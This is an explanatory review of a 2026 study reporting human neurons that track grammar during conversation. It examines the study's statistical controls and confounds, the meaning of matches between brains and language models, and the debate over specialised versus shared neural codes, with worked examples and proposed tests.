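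Pitch is only one part of sound, and the accounts mention no control for consonants, vowels or stress, which differ between parts of speech. Many English verbs end in "-ed" or "-ing", and speakers stress the first syllable of "record" and "permit" as nouns but the second as verbs. In the hospital's 2024 study of speaking, nearly half the neurons changed their firing with the sounds of the next word. A neuron that helps to prepare an ending or a stress pattern could therefore look like a grammar neuron.

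The timing is some evidence that the activity doesn't just reflect preparation of the word's own sounds. In the 2024 study, individual sounds were easiest to decode about 200 milliseconds before the word, while the activity in the June study reportedly peaked a full second before it. Sound preparation would have to start unusually early to explain that peak. The sounds of earlier words are harder to rule out, because the patient is often still saying another word a second before.

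### Swapped sentences and meaningless words

Dolan describes two control tests of the language-model analysis. The team gave the model randomly swapped sentences in one test and meaningless substitute words in the other. With either input, the models could no longer predict the neurons' firing.

The right sentences fitted the neurons' firing better than the wrong ones did, which is good evidence against an accidental match. A model with hundreds of weights can fit a few hundred words of pure noise. If that had happened here, the wrong sentences could have fitted about as well as the right ones.

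Swapping one sentence for another changes more than the meaning, so the tests don't establish Dolan's conclusion that the cells were tracking "the genuine meaning and flow of the conversation". If the researchers replace "My sister sold her old car" with "The bus was late again", the lengths of the words, their parts of speech and how common they are also change. A neuron that followed only word length would fail this test as thoroughly as one that followed meaning.

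"My brother read his new book" would be a more informative replacement, because each word has the same part of speech, depth and grammatical link as the word it replaces. If the predictions stayed accurate after that swap, they would depend mostly on grammar; otherwise, they would depend at least partly on the particular words. The accounts contain no mention of matched replacements like this.

Meaningless words raise a further problem, since a prediction can fail because such input is new to the model. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, addressed this in a brain-scanning study by fitting their models once to normal sentences and once to altered ones. The pattern of results was much the same, so unfamiliar input did not explain it. It is unclear whether the June team did something similar.

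Both of Dolan's controls apply to the analysis of context. The shares of neurons whose activity varied with part of speech, depth and dependency links come from other tests, which need their own controls for chance results.

### Epilepsy

The team chose sites with intact language function, which makes it less likely that damaged tissue produced the results, but Dolan does not explain how the researchers checked this. In an earlier study from Williams's group, participants took a test before surgery and scored 97.5% on average (Lee, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2018, *Neural encoding and production of functional morphemes in the posterior temporal lobe*).

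A high score shows that a person uses language normally, but their brain may still organise it in an unusual way. Epilepsy that begins in childhood can shift language functions to the right hemisphere, and anti-seizure drugs affect how neurons fire.

In the hospital's two 2024 studies, researchers found neurons selective for speech sounds and word meanings in people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, so selectivity for words is not limited to people with epilepsy. But the researchers barely examined grammar, so those studies can't confirm the June results on phrase depth or on subjects and objects.

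### 579 neurons and many tests

At the common 5% threshold, about 29 of the 579 neurons would pass each test by chance. The typical variation around this number is

√(579 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 5.

Roughly 53 neurons followed part of speech. That exceeds the 29 expected by chance by more than four times the typical variation of five, but the calculation assumes that the neurons are independent. Neurons in the same patient often become more or less active together, for instance as the patient gets tired, so false positives tend to come in groups and their number varies by more than five.

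Part of speech also invites several tests per neuron. Suppose the team had compared each of six word classes with all other words. If the six tests were independent, a neuron that followed none of the classes would pass at least one test with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

About 150 of the 579 neurons would then pass by chance, nearly three times the number the team reported, so the researchers must have used fewer tests or a stricter threshold.

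The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For six word classes, it lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.83% per test and brings the expected number of false positives back to about 29. Dividing by the number of neurons is much stricter. With one test per neuron, the threshold would be 5% divided by 579, or about 0.009%. The chance of even one false positive among all the neurons would then be at most 5%, but the test would miss many real, weak responses.

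A popular compromise limits the share of false positives among the neurons that pass. The computer ranks the neurons from the strongest result to the weakest and sets a threshold that depends on how many it accepts. For 53 accepted neurons and a limit of 5%, the threshold is

0.05 × 53/579 ≈ 0.0046.

About three of the 53 neurons would be expected by chance (579 × 0.0046). With the uncorrected 5% threshold, more than half could be false positives. The meaning of "9% of neurons" therefore depends heavily on the choice of correction.

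Shuffling the labels gives the probabilities used in these corrections. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the probability is about 1.2%. This method works well for neurons that rarely fire, whose spike counts don't follow a bell curve.

Shuffling does not correct for the number of tests, so researchers often combine it with a correction that does. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 shuffles and a Bonferroni correction for several recording sites and two time periods. That would be too few shuffles for a Bonferroni correction across 579 neurons, which needs more than 11,000 to measure such small probabilities. Researchers can also give all the neurons in a session the same shuffled labels and count how many pass the test, which accounts for neurons firing together.

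The accounts by NIH, the hospital, Dolan and Sares don't describe the correction the June team used. News reports and summaries usually leave out such details, so the omission is no sign that the team neglected it. The 2024 study of word meanings corrected for its nine word groups, and its first author, Mohsen Jamali, is also an author of the June paper.

### What usually comes with a noun

Even a perfect correction for chance would not remove confounds, which are other properties that vary with the one under study. Common English verbs such as "go" and "get" are short, while many nouns are longer and rarer. Verbs tend to come in the middle of a sentence, and nouns often end it. A neuron that responded to length, frequency or position could therefore pass a test for part of speech. Function words, such as "the" and "of", also differ from nouns and verbs in how they are pronounced. Kauf and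 colleagues note that speakers shorten them because listeners can easily predict them.

People often say "the" or "her" shortly before a noun, so a neuron that responded to saying "the" would seem to anticipate nouns. Speakers also tend to pause before less common words. If pauses come before nouns more often than before other words, a neuron that fires more during silence would seem to prefer nouns.

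In an experiment with prepared sentences, researchers can balance these properties in advance, for example by comparing "I went for a walk" with "I usually walk", where the noun and the verb look and sound almost the same. Such pairs occur only occasionally in free conversation, so 10,460 words spread over 14 sessions may contain too few of them to test an individual neuron.

The alternative is to deal with the confounds statistically. Suppose length, frequency and position together explain 4% of the variation in a neuron's firing. The grammatical labels alone explain 5%, and everything combined explains 6%. The labels then add

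6 − 4 = 2 percentage points

beyond the simple properties. The other 3 points could belong to either, and no calculation on the same data can settle which. The accounts don't say how much the June labels added in this sense.

A simple property can also be hard to spot inside a complicated one. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) gives an example from brain scanning, where one set of measurements from the last layer of a language model depended almost entirely on how many words fell within each scan.

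### Neighbouring words are not independent

A session of 750 words contains fewer than 750 independent pieces of evidence. At three words a second, words begin about 0.33 seconds apart. If the researchers count spikes over the half second before each word, the windows for neighbouring words overlap by a third. Spikes in the overlap count towards both words, so the two counts have a correlation of about 0.33 even if the neuron fires at random.

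This matters most when the labels of neighbouring words are also alike. In "My sister sold her old car", the depths are 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Suppose that the depths of neighbouring words have a correlation of 0.6. If only immediate neighbours matter, the number of independent words is about

750 / (1 + 2 × 0.33 × 0.6) ≈ 540.

Slow changes in firing, which can last for minutes, would reduce the number further. This is less of a problem for part of speech, because the words before and after a noun are often not nouns.

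Ordinary shuffling can hide this problem. It breaks up the runs of similar depths, which makes accidental matches weaker in the shuffled data than in the real conversation. As a result, too many neurons pass. A better method is to slide the whole list of labels along by, say, 100 words, so that each word gets another word's label but the runs remain.

Neighbouring text can also make a decoder look better than it is. When Kauf and colleagues replaced the model's version of each sentence with another sentence from the same short passage, the model's match with brain activity fell by only about 13%. The drop was small partly because the procedure left about half of the sentences in place, but the main pattern held when they reduced that share to 17%. A decoder trained on most of a conversation can therefore benefit from what neighbouring sentences share when it is tested on the remaining words.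 Testing it on a separate stretch of conversation, as Zada and colleagues did, reduces this advantage. The accounts of the June study don't explain how the team divided its data for training and testing.

### What a match with a language model shows

Researchers disagree about what it means when a language model's embeddings predict brain activity. Kauf and colleagues investigated which parts of a sentence make the prediction work. They used brain scans of ten people reading 627 sentences to fit a mapping from GPT2-XL's embeddings of those sentences to activity in the language areas. They then altered the sentences they gave to GPT2-XL and tested how well its embeddings still predicted the brain's response to the originals.

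| What GPT2-XL received | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 |
| The same words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Only the nouns | 0.21 |
| Only the function words | 0.06 |
| A list of random words | 0.03 |
| A different sentence chosen at random | 0.01 |

Reversing the sentence lowered the match by about a quarter, while keeping only the function words lowered it by 83%. Our example would become "car old her sold sister my" in the first case and "my her" in the second. Kauf and colleagues concluded that word meanings contributed much more to the match than sentence structure did. The original sentences scored about as high as the researchers' estimate of the best possible score, 0.32, so a score near the maximum for this kind of data did not require much sensitivity to word order.

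The scans don't show that the brain ignores grammar. People can easily tell who sold what from "sister", "sold" and "car", even in the wrong order. Kauf and colleagues point out that people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" usually understand that the daughter received the candle. Scans also combine the activity of large numbers of neurons, which could hide scattered grammar neurons like those in the June study.

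The June findings on grammar rest mainly on labels from parsers, so they don't depend on the general match that Kauf and colleagues examined. The findings on context do depend on embeddings, and the scans are a reason to be cautious about them. Neurons that match a contextual embedding may be responding to the meanings of nearby words but not to how the sentence combines them.

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) cites a 2024 argument that two even simpler factors, sentence length and word position, explain much of the models' success. It adds that researchers currently have no criterion for distinguishing a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

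*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) partly supports this view, because it found that information about word position was important for the match. But the study also tested three models with a similar design and very different training data, and concluded that the match was specific to models of human language. Models can represent position regardless of their training data, so position alone is unlikely to explain the match.

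Peer reviewers raised related concerns about *Scale matters*, which compared language models of different sizes with brain recordings from people listening to a story. One reviewer asked for comparisons with an untrained model, word frequency and speech sounds. The researchers added them, along with parts of speech and dependency links, and the trained models' contextual embeddings predicted brain activity better than any of these. The untrained model did best before its first layer, where each word has a random list of numbers that is the same every time the word occurs. Just identifying repeated words can therefore improve a model's predictions.

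These additions answer the objection that simple features do just as well, but they don't show how much the language model adds beyond what those features explain. The same reviewer asked whether the embeddings captured the structure of language or only the meanings of words. The researchers replied that by "structure" they meant meaning and context as well as grammar, so their result can't show whether the embeddings capture grammar in particular.

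*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found the same match between brains and language models in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The predictability of each word did not explain which model layers matched best. This is evidence against the idea that brains and models match because both predict the next word. The paper concluded that the match is more robust than researchers had thought, but less informative about whether brains and models share computations.

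Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in a review in *Linguistics and human brain*, accept a match between language models and brain activity as evidence that the models capture something relevant to how people process language. But they want behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before anyone claims a shared mechanism. To test for grammar, they suggest checking whether sentence structure explains brain activity beyond what the predictability and meaning of the words explain. The depth neurons in the June study would be good candidates for this test, but the accounts don't say whether the team tried it.

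### Whether the neurons are necessary

A neuron's firing could track grammar without helping to build the sentence, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without affecting it. The neuron might instead receive a copy of the grammatical information, perhaps to monitor speech for mistakes. Firing before the word is spoken makes a role in planning more plausible, but a copy of the plan could also arrive that early.

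Researchers have to disturb a piece of brain tissue, or study people who have lost it, to find out whether grammar depends on it. Lee and colleagues did both. In their main task, patients having brain surgery heard the start of a sentence, such as "Yesterday, we", saw the word "talk" on a screen, and had to say "talked". As the word appeared, the researchers passed a current through a small area of the brain's surface for two seconds.

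In nine patients, the researchers found a site at the back of the left superior temporal gyrus where stimulation caused errors on 55.6% of trials when patients had to supply the correct word form, but only 6.4% when they just had to read it off the screen. Patients could still name pictures without error during stimulation there, whereas stimulation about a centimetre away disrupted all the tasks. The 55.6% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the nine sites for their effect on word endings. The stronger evidence is that they found such a site in all nine patients whose surgery exposed this region and in none of the 12 patients they stimulated elsewhere.

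The researchers in the 2018 study also recorded local field potentials in five other patients. Activity related to changing the word form peaked about 0.9 seconds before speech, earlier than in the other studies of speakers and close to the one second reported in the June 2026 study. The two times are not directly comparable, because the patients in 2018 had to work out a correction before they could answer.

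Finally, the researchers tested two people from whom surgeons had removed about two centimetres of tissue in the same region. These two patients made errors on 18% and 28% of the trials that required a change of word form, compared with 3% for six people who had lost tissue further forward. This suggests that the region is necessary for normal performance, but there were only two patients, and Lee and colleagues could not rule out damage to the fibres that connect the region with the frontal lobe.

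*A New Clue to Where Speech Originates in the Brain* (National Geographic, 2026) describes more recent work on the same part of the brain, a University of California, San Francisco, study published in November. Neurons there became active about a quarter of a second before a word, and when the researchers disrupted this activity during surgery, patients struggled with their words. Müge Özker Sertel of Radboud University, who was not involved, said the timing strengthens the case that the region helps to generate words rather than just monitoring them afterwards. The region varies from the size of a bean to the size of a nickel, which may be why similar strokes affect people's speech differently.

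None of this shows that any single neuron is necessary. The current in the 2018 study affected about a cubic centimetre of brain, which contains millions of neurons. If grammar and meaning neurons are neighbours, as the June results suggest, the current would disturb both. Researchers can make chosen neurons in animals sensitive to light and switch them off, but they can't use this method to study sentences, which animals don't produce. For now, stimulation can show that grammar depends on a region, while recordings show which features of speech the activity of individual neurons there tracks.

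### One language, eight people

Cai told Dolan that the study was "an initial map" and "not the complete picture". She said future work should cover more brain regions, include comprehension and writing, and test whether the findings hold in other contexts and populations. The analysis also left out tone of voice. "You sold the car" can be a statement or an astonished question, depending on tone, but a parser working from the words alone would give both versions the same labels.

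All the conversations were in English, according to NIH. Zhang and colleagues warn that studies of only a few languages can't separate general principles of language from features specific to those languages. A language with a different word order could also help separate the effects of a word's depth from those of its position. In Japanese, the verb normally comes last, as in "My sister her old car sold", so the deepest words would be in the middle of the sentence instead of at the end.

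The number of patients limits the conclusions as well. Suppose that all eight had neurons that followed part of speech. If only 69% of people had such neurons, eight out of eight would still happen about one time in 20:

0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05.

The accounts don't say how many of the eight patients had each kind of neuron. Even if all eight had them, a quarter of people could still lack them in the areas the team recorded. And because the arrays were in different places, a kind that wasn't found in one patient might have been present but just out of the electrodes' reach.

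## Specialised cells or a code shared across many cells

Researchers disagree about whether individual neurons specialise in different aspects of language. Williams and his colleagues interpret their June result as evidence that they do. 季 quotes the team's conclusion that the study identified the most basic cellular units for encoding language. On this view, some cells encode grammar and others encode meaning, and the brain combines their signals to build a sentence.

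Nastase and colleagues argued in *Neuron* in October 2026 that language instead depends on patterns of activity across large groups of neurons, with each neuron taking part in many patterns. They expect overlapping groups of neurons to carry grammar and meaning "in a mixed and graded fashion", and suspect that the distinction between the two matters little to how the brain computes.

Both sides agree that groups of neurons matter, but they disagree about what each neuron contributes to the group. According to NIH, the June team found language features in the activity of both individual neurons and groups. In 2024, Jamali and colleagues mapped word meanings using the combined activity of all 133 neurons from their tungsten recordings.

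### How mixed neurons can keep grammar and meaning apart

Suppose two neurons both respond to what a noun means and to its role in the sentence. Their invented firing rates, in spikes per second, are in the second and third columns:

| Next word | Neuron A | Neuron B | 2A + B | A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sister" as subject | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| "sister" as direct object | 8 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| "car" as subject | 2 | 6 | 10 | −10 |
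| "car" as direct object | 6 | 8 | 20 | −10 |

Neither neuron is specialised, since both rates change with the word and with its role. But 2A + B is 10 whenever the word is a subject and 20 whenever it is a direct object. A third neuron could recover the role by receiving input from both, with a connection from A twice as strong as the one from B. Another could recover the word from A − 2B, because some connections reduce firing.

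The brain could keep grammar and meaning separate even if every neuron responded to both. Successfully decoding grammar is therefore not evidence that grammar has its own cells. Finding cells that respond to both also doesn't show that the brain treats grammar and meaning as the same thing.

### The case for a shared code

Nastase and colleagues begin by observing that grammar and meaning are hard to separate in language itself. English speakers say "He made her sad" and "He drove her crazy", but not "He drove her sad", because this use of "drive" goes with adjectives for losing one's composure. A rule stated only in terms of verbs and adjectives can't explain why the last sentence sounds wrong.

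They then point to language models, which produce fluent sentences without being explicitly taught categories such as nouns. Researchers can recover parts of speech and sentence structure from the models' embeddings, where this grammatical information is mixed with meaning. Even components that seem to have a grammatical role are also affected by meaning. For example, some attention heads, which adjust a word's embedding using earlier words, appear to pick out direct objects but are also sensitive to whether the resulting meaning is plausible.

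Language models can produce good language without separate stores for grammar and meaning, but the brain might still have them. Nastase and colleagues accept that matching embeddings to brain activity has limits, and defend the narrower claim that brains and models both represent language in distributed patterns.

Much of their brain evidence comes from scans in which the same areas respond to both sentence structure and word meaning. This is weak evidence against specialised neurons, because a scan would combine the signals from neighbouring grammar and meaning neurons like those in the June study.

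Nastase and colleagues acknowledge two kinds of evidence that seem to conflict with their view. Some neurons, known as concept cells, respond to one person or thing, and some brain injuries damage one language ability while leaving others largely intact. They suggest that researchers might explain both by building language models in which fewer units are active at once, or in which units with similar roles lie close together.

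They also warn against assuming that a network uses every feature that researchers can decode from it. For example, firing that rises with a word's depth does not prove that the brain builds anything like a parser's nested phrases.

### Recordings from the language areas

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for neurons that follow particular features of language by recording more than 1,000 neurons in 21 people with epilepsy. The patients read each of 152 sentences three times and heard each three times. The sentences were two to five words long, and many, such as "He smiles" and "They smile", differed in a single grammatical feature. The researchers fitted encoding models to each neuron's firing, then removed groups of features to see how much worse the models' predictions became.

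Some neurons responded very specifically to letters and sounds. One neuron, in a region involved in reading, responded to "w" in the middle or at the end of a word, as in "flowers", but not at the beginning, as in "will". Another responded to the "sh" in "she" and the similar sound at the start of "jam".

In the middle temporal gyrus and around Broca's area, several neurons responded to both written and spoken sentences, and one fired slightly more for questions than for statements. But the team found no neuron that was strongly selective for a single higher-level feature, such as one aspect of grammar. It suggested that the brain uses specialised cells for letters and sounds, but may represent grammar and meaning in patterns spread across more cells.

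This may be compatible with the June result, in which roughly a third of the neurons followed grammar, because a neuron can follow grammar without being strongly selective for only one grammatical feature. The Los Angeles team also recorded few neurons in the language areas, because most of its fine electrodes were in the inner part of the temporal lobe. Sentences of two to five words are also a poor test of phrase depth, the feature that the largest share of neurons followed in the June study.

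In *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied recordings from two patients who were trying to speak. Both had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Each patient had four arrays, each with 64 electrodes in a square 3.2 millimetres wide. Six of the eight arrays were in areas that control movement and two were in Broca's area. The patients attempted about 20,400 sentences that they had read on a screen, compared with 1,895 sentences in the June study.

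For each array, the researchers listed the ten electrodes whose signals they could best predict from speech sounds, the ten best for syllables and the ten best for words, with embeddings standing for the words. On average, 9.3 electrodes were on all three lists. If the lists had been unrelated, the expected number would have been

64 × (10/64)³ ≈ 0.24.

This striking overlap may partly reflect the quality of the electrodes. An electrode surrounded by active cells gives a clear signal for almost anything, so it could be on all three lists even if the cells around it had different functions. Gadonneix and colleagues also counted every spike above a threshold without sorting them by neuron. Their recordings therefore show that the same tiny patch of cortex carries information about both sounds and words, but not whether individual cells do.

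The features were related as well. "Car" always contains the same sounds, so a signal that tracks those sounds will also help to predict the word's embedding. Gadonneix and colleagues acknowledge that this may have increased the overlap. However, they could decode words well before the sounds in them, which is evidence that the word signal was more than a by-product of the sounds. But the patients had just read the sentences, and an early peak in word decoding coincided with the text appearing on the screen.

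Some electrodes were sharply tuned to particular sounds, syllables or words, even though the patches as a whole carried information about all three. Finding a few specialised cells therefore does not rule out a shared code.

The patterns also changed over time. A decoder trained on activity one second before a speech sound failed on activity one second after it, although the later activity still contained information about the sound. On average, a pattern remained usable for about 1.0 second for sounds and 2.5 seconds for words. Gadonneix and colleagues suggest that these changes allow the same cells to represent several successive words without interference. If so, a neuron's apparent role may depend on when researchers measure its activity. A cell that encodes part of speech a second before a word might encode something else while the person says it.

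Adam Morgan and Adeen Flinker of New York University compared brain activity when people said single words and when they said whole sentences. According to NYU Tandon's *Syntax on the brain*, ten patients with epilepsy first said six words in isolation while electrodes recorded from the surface of the brain. The researchers trained a program to recognise each word's pattern of activity, then looked for those patterns when the patients used the same words to describe cartoon scenes.

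In areas that control movement and touch, the patterns followed the order of the spoken words. In the inferior and middle frontal gyri, the activity reflected both the word and whether it was the subject or object. When patients said passive sentences such as "Frankenstein was hit by Dracula", activity representing each name continued in these gyri throughout the sentence, even while the patient was saying the other name.

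Nastase and colleagues would expect a pattern that combines a word with its role. But a group of word neurons next to a group of role neurons could have produced the same result at a surface electrode. The middle frontal gyrus is also where the hospital's two 2024 studies recorded single neurons, so it is a promising place to test which explanation is right.

### Word meaning in the hippocampus

Several of the strongest arguments for a shared code come from the hippocampus, which lies outside the main language areas. In a study published in *Nature Neuroscience*, a group at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston recorded hippocampal neurons in ten people with epilepsy as they listened to stories. Each word produced a response across a group of neurons, and the responses reflected meaning even after the researchers accounted for sounds and grammar, as Губайловский reports in *Исследование,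 основанное на модели LLM, показало, как клетки мозга кодируют значение слов*.

Yan and Hayden (2026), in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, describe a larger set of recordings from the same group. Electrodes recorded 498 neurons in fifteen patients as they listened to 47 minutes of stories containing 7,346 words. The researchers analysed only the nouns. They found 13 common patterns of activity and checked whether the words that went with each pattern had similar meanings. The words had similar meanings for one pattern. For eight others, they were no more similar in meaning than randomly chosen words, and for the remaining four they were less similar.

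Yan and Hayden conclude that one neuron typically responds to several unrelated meanings. They borrow a term from research on language models, "superposition", for a code that represents more things than it has neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three words by changing their firing as follows:

| Word | Change in neuron A | Change in neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| rain | +4 | 0 |
| dad | −2 | +3.5 |
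| salad | −2 | −3.5 |

Each word has its own combination of changes, but no neuron is dedicated to a single word. The drawback is that words represented at the same time interfere with each other. For "rain" and "dad" together, the changes would add up to +2 and +3.5, and the signal for each word would be only half as strong. Yan and Hayden argue that superposition suits language because most meanings rarely occur together.

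The argument works less well for combining grammar with meaning. Every word has both a grammatical role and a meaning, so the brain cannot rely on the two rarely occurring together. It could avoid the interference by using separate cells, or by using combinations that stay distinct, as with "sister" and "car".

To test the alternative, the Baylor team simulated concept cells that responded to between 0.2% and 1% of concepts. The real neurons looked very different. This rules out a code made up only of extreme specialists, but the June team was not proposing one. A common measure of how narrowly a neuron responds shows how large the difference is:

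sparseness = 1 − (average rate)² / (average of the squared rates).

A cell that fires 10 times a second for one word in a hundred, and is otherwise silent, scores 0.99. Yan and Hayden's neurons averaged 0.37 on a measure of this kind, on which 0 means the same response to every word. Now take a "food neuron" like those in the hospital's 2024 listening study, and suppose it fires 8 times a second for one word in nine and 4 times a second for the rest. Its average rate is 4.44 and the average of its squared rates is 21.3, so it scores

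1 − 4.44²/21.3 ≈ 0.07.

By this measure, the supposedly specialised neuron responds more broadly than the average neuron in the study that argues against specialisation. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because random variation in real recordings raises the score. But they show that "specialised" and "shared" can describe cells that behave in much the same way. The food neuron counts as specialised because the words it prefers are related, even though it responds to everything.

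Another reason for caution about the unrelated meanings is that the detailed map of each neuron's preferences depends partly on a model. The researchers used the model to predict how each neuron would respond to 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients had never heard during the recording. They repeated the analysis with a different type of model, designed to favour narrow responses, and got the same results.

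### Two languages, one arrangement

Yan, Chavez and colleagues (2026) recorded from the hippocampus in speakers of English and Spanish, taking up Williams's question of whether bilingual people use the same neurons for both languages. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, the neurons organised meaning in a way that went beyond either language.

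The relationships between meanings stayed the same in English and Spanish, although the two languages did not simply use identical neurons. If two words produced similar patterns in English, their Spanish equivalents tended to as well. Baylor College of Medicine describes each language as having its own way of reading the shared arrangement. If this is right, a list of the neurons that respond to "apple" in English would not show what the two languages have in common.

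The result is good evidence that patterns across neurons matter for meaning. It doesn't show how specialised the individual cells are, because the arrangement of meanings could be the same whether each neuron responded to related words or to unrelated ones.

### Whether the surrounding story changes a neuron's response

Yan and Hayden report that neurons' preferences changed from one story to another in all 15 patients. They also found that models in which context altered a neuron's response to the word itself predicted firing better than models in which context simply raised or lowered the neuron's firing. This was true for nearly every length of context they tried. About a quarter of the neurons showed a clear response only in the models where context altered the response to the word.

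Other recordings from the same part of the brain support the opposite view. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, patients learned two different stories about the same person or place. While the patients were learning the stories, 97% of the neurons that responded to the person or place did so regardless of the story. When the patients recalled the stories, all of the responding neurons did so. The researchers could tell from the neurons' activity which person or place a story was about, but not which of the two stories it was.

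In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) found one group of neurons for the content of a memory and another for its context, and the two groups worked together. This suggests a compromise between specialised cells and a shared code, in which combining content and context depends on many cells, but those cells have different roles.

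Yan and Hayden suggest that experiments with isolated concepts are more likely to find neurons with one dedicated meaning, while natural speech is more likely to reveal mixed responses. That may explain many of the older findings on concept cells, but not the 97% result, which also came from stories. A more likely reason for the difference is the choice of neurons. That study followed neurons that already responded to a particular person or place, whereas the Baylor team analysed responses to nouns of every kind across its whole sample. A few stable concept cells could easily exist among many neurons whose responses change.

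The Baylor group also examined the effect of individual preceding words. Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, recorded 356 neurons in ten people who listened to the same 47 minutes of stories. They tested whether the response to a word was a weighted sum, for example

response to "car" in "her old car" = car + 0.4 × old + 0.1 × her,

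where each word stands for the pattern of firing it produces on its own and the weights are invented. Language models also give some earlier words more weight than others.

The neurons' responses reflected a weighted sum of this kind, and their weights resembled those inferred for GPT-2. The average correlation was 0.23 in the best case, and the match was statistically significant for 16% of the words tested individually. The neurons' firing also varied with a word's position in its clause, but one such position signal explained only about 1.5% of the variation in firing. When the researchers repeated the analysis using a fifth of the test data, the effect of preceding words was no longer significant, which they attributed to the smaller sample.

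Nastase, who favours a shared code, summed up his main reaction to the preprint in *Open reviews* (2026) as "Convince me this isn't just temporal autocorrelation." Neighbouring words are related, so a response to "car" may seem to include "old" even if no process combines them. He asked for shuffling that keeps neighbouring words together and for tests on separate stretches of speech.

Nastase also questioned whether the effect was purely about meaning, because a word's position is closer to grammar. The preprint, *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, had "semantic" in its subtitle. He proposed "linguistic" instead, and the published title uses that word.

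### Grammar in the hippocampus

Most of the hippocampus studies concern meaning, but some recordings include grammar. In one set, patients listened to podcasts while researchers recorded from the hippocampus and two frontal regions outside the classic language areas. The researchers then compared the neural patterns for pairs of words. The change in the pattern from a singular noun to its plural was similar for different nouns. They found consistent changes like this for grammatical number and case, and for differences of meaning such as opposites. The pattern for plural nouns was more reliable in the hippocampus, while the pattern for verb forms was more reliable in one of the frontal regions.

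Williams and Cash worked with the Baylor group on a preprint about patients under general anaesthesia, *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus* (Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The team later published its results in *Nature*. According to Particle.news' *Under Anesthesia, the Human Hippocampus Parses Language and Anticipates Words*, neurons in seven patients carried information about parts of speech and meaning at levels similar to those in awake people.

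Neurons in unconscious patients still distinguished between kinds of word, even though the patients weren't producing sentences and remembered nothing afterwards. This makes it harder to infer a neuron's function from what its firing correlates with.

### Whether the results conflict

The studies differ so much in their methods that few of their results can contradict one another directly.

| Where the team worked | Brain area | What patients did | What the electrodes recorded |
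|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, June 2026 | Front and side of the brain | Talked freely | Single neurons |
| Los Angeles | Many areas, mostly the inner temporal lobe | Read and listened to short sentences | Single neurons and field potentials |
| Paris and Meta | Mostly areas that control movement | Tried to say sentences shown on a screen | Spikes of neighbouring cells combined |
| New York | Surface of the brain | Said words and described cartoons | Combined activity of many cells |
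| Houston | Mostly the hippocampus | Mostly listened to stories | Single neurons |

Only the June team examined grammar in single neurons of the language areas while people were speaking. Perhaps the hippocampus uses a shared code for meaning while Broca's area and its neighbours use more specialised cells. The hippocampus helps to form memories of particular events, and combining a word with its context would be especially useful for that.

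Speaking and listening may also require different codes. The preprint *Mirror manifolds* describes partly overlapping patterns for the two in the hippocampus. People in a conversation have to track both the general meaning of a word such as "hand" and whose hand the speaker means. A neuron could thus seem specialised when researchers examine only one activity and mixed when they examine both.

The studies differ most importantly in their statistical tests. In the June study, a neuron counted as a grammar neuron if its firing varied reliably with a grammatical label. The Los Angeles team looked for neurons that were strongly selective for one feature above all others, while Yan and Hayden tested whether the words a neuron preferred had related meanings. A neuron that fired slightly more before nouns and also responded to several unrelated meanings could pass the June study's test and still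 count as part of a shared code in Yan and Hayden's.

The clearest remaining disagreement is over how many neurons respond to both grammar and meaning. Nastase and colleagues expect this overlap to be widespread, but the June team found it in only 2% of neurons. That result points towards Williams's reading, though the tests may have missed weak responses.

### Tests that could separate the two positions

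Counting the neurons that pass tests for grammar and meaning cannot show whether the cells are specialised. Suppose every neuron encoded a random mixture of grammar and meaning, with strengths drawn from two independent bell curves centred on zero, and researchers could detect only strengths more than 1.5 standard deviations from zero. About 13% of neurons would pass the grammar test, 13% would pass the meaning test and 1.8% would pass both. Of the neurons that passed at least one test, 93% would pass only one and so look specialised, even though their strengths were random.

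Researchers could learn more by comparing response strengths directly instead of classing each neuron as a pass or a fail. They could plot each neuron as a point, with the strength of its response to grammar on the horizontal axis and to meaning on the vertical axis, using the same scale for both. Specialised neurons would lie close to the axes and form a plus sign, while neurons with random mixtures of the two responses would form a round cloud.

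For example, researchers could count the neurons within 15 degrees of an axis. The four arms of the plus sign would then cover 120 of the 360 degrees, so a third of randomly mixed neurons would fall inside them by chance. Among 100 neurons, that would be about 33, give or take five. If 60 fell inside, the neurons would clearly tend to specialise. The recordings would have to be long, because random errors in strengths measured from short ones would blur a plus sign into a cloud.

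The team could also test this with the June study's data by removing the roughly 190 neurons whose activity followed grammar and training a decoder on the remaining 390. The decoder should do little better than chance if only specialised cells carry grammar, but fairly well if grammar is spread thinly across most neurons. The team would need to select the grammar neurons using one part of each conversation and test the decoder on another. The selection would inevitably miss some grammar neurons, so a result slightly better than chance would be only weak evidence for a shared code.

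Prepared sentences would also help. Patients could describe scenes in which Dracula hits Frankenstein or Frankenstein hits Dracula, using both active and passive sentences. A neuron that tracks only the direct object should change its firing by the same amount for either name. If the change depended on the name, the neuron would be combining grammar with meaning, which a simple division of labour between neurons would not predict. Having the same patients also listen to the sentences would show whether each neuron kept its role during listening.

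## Speech implants, and what language neurons could add

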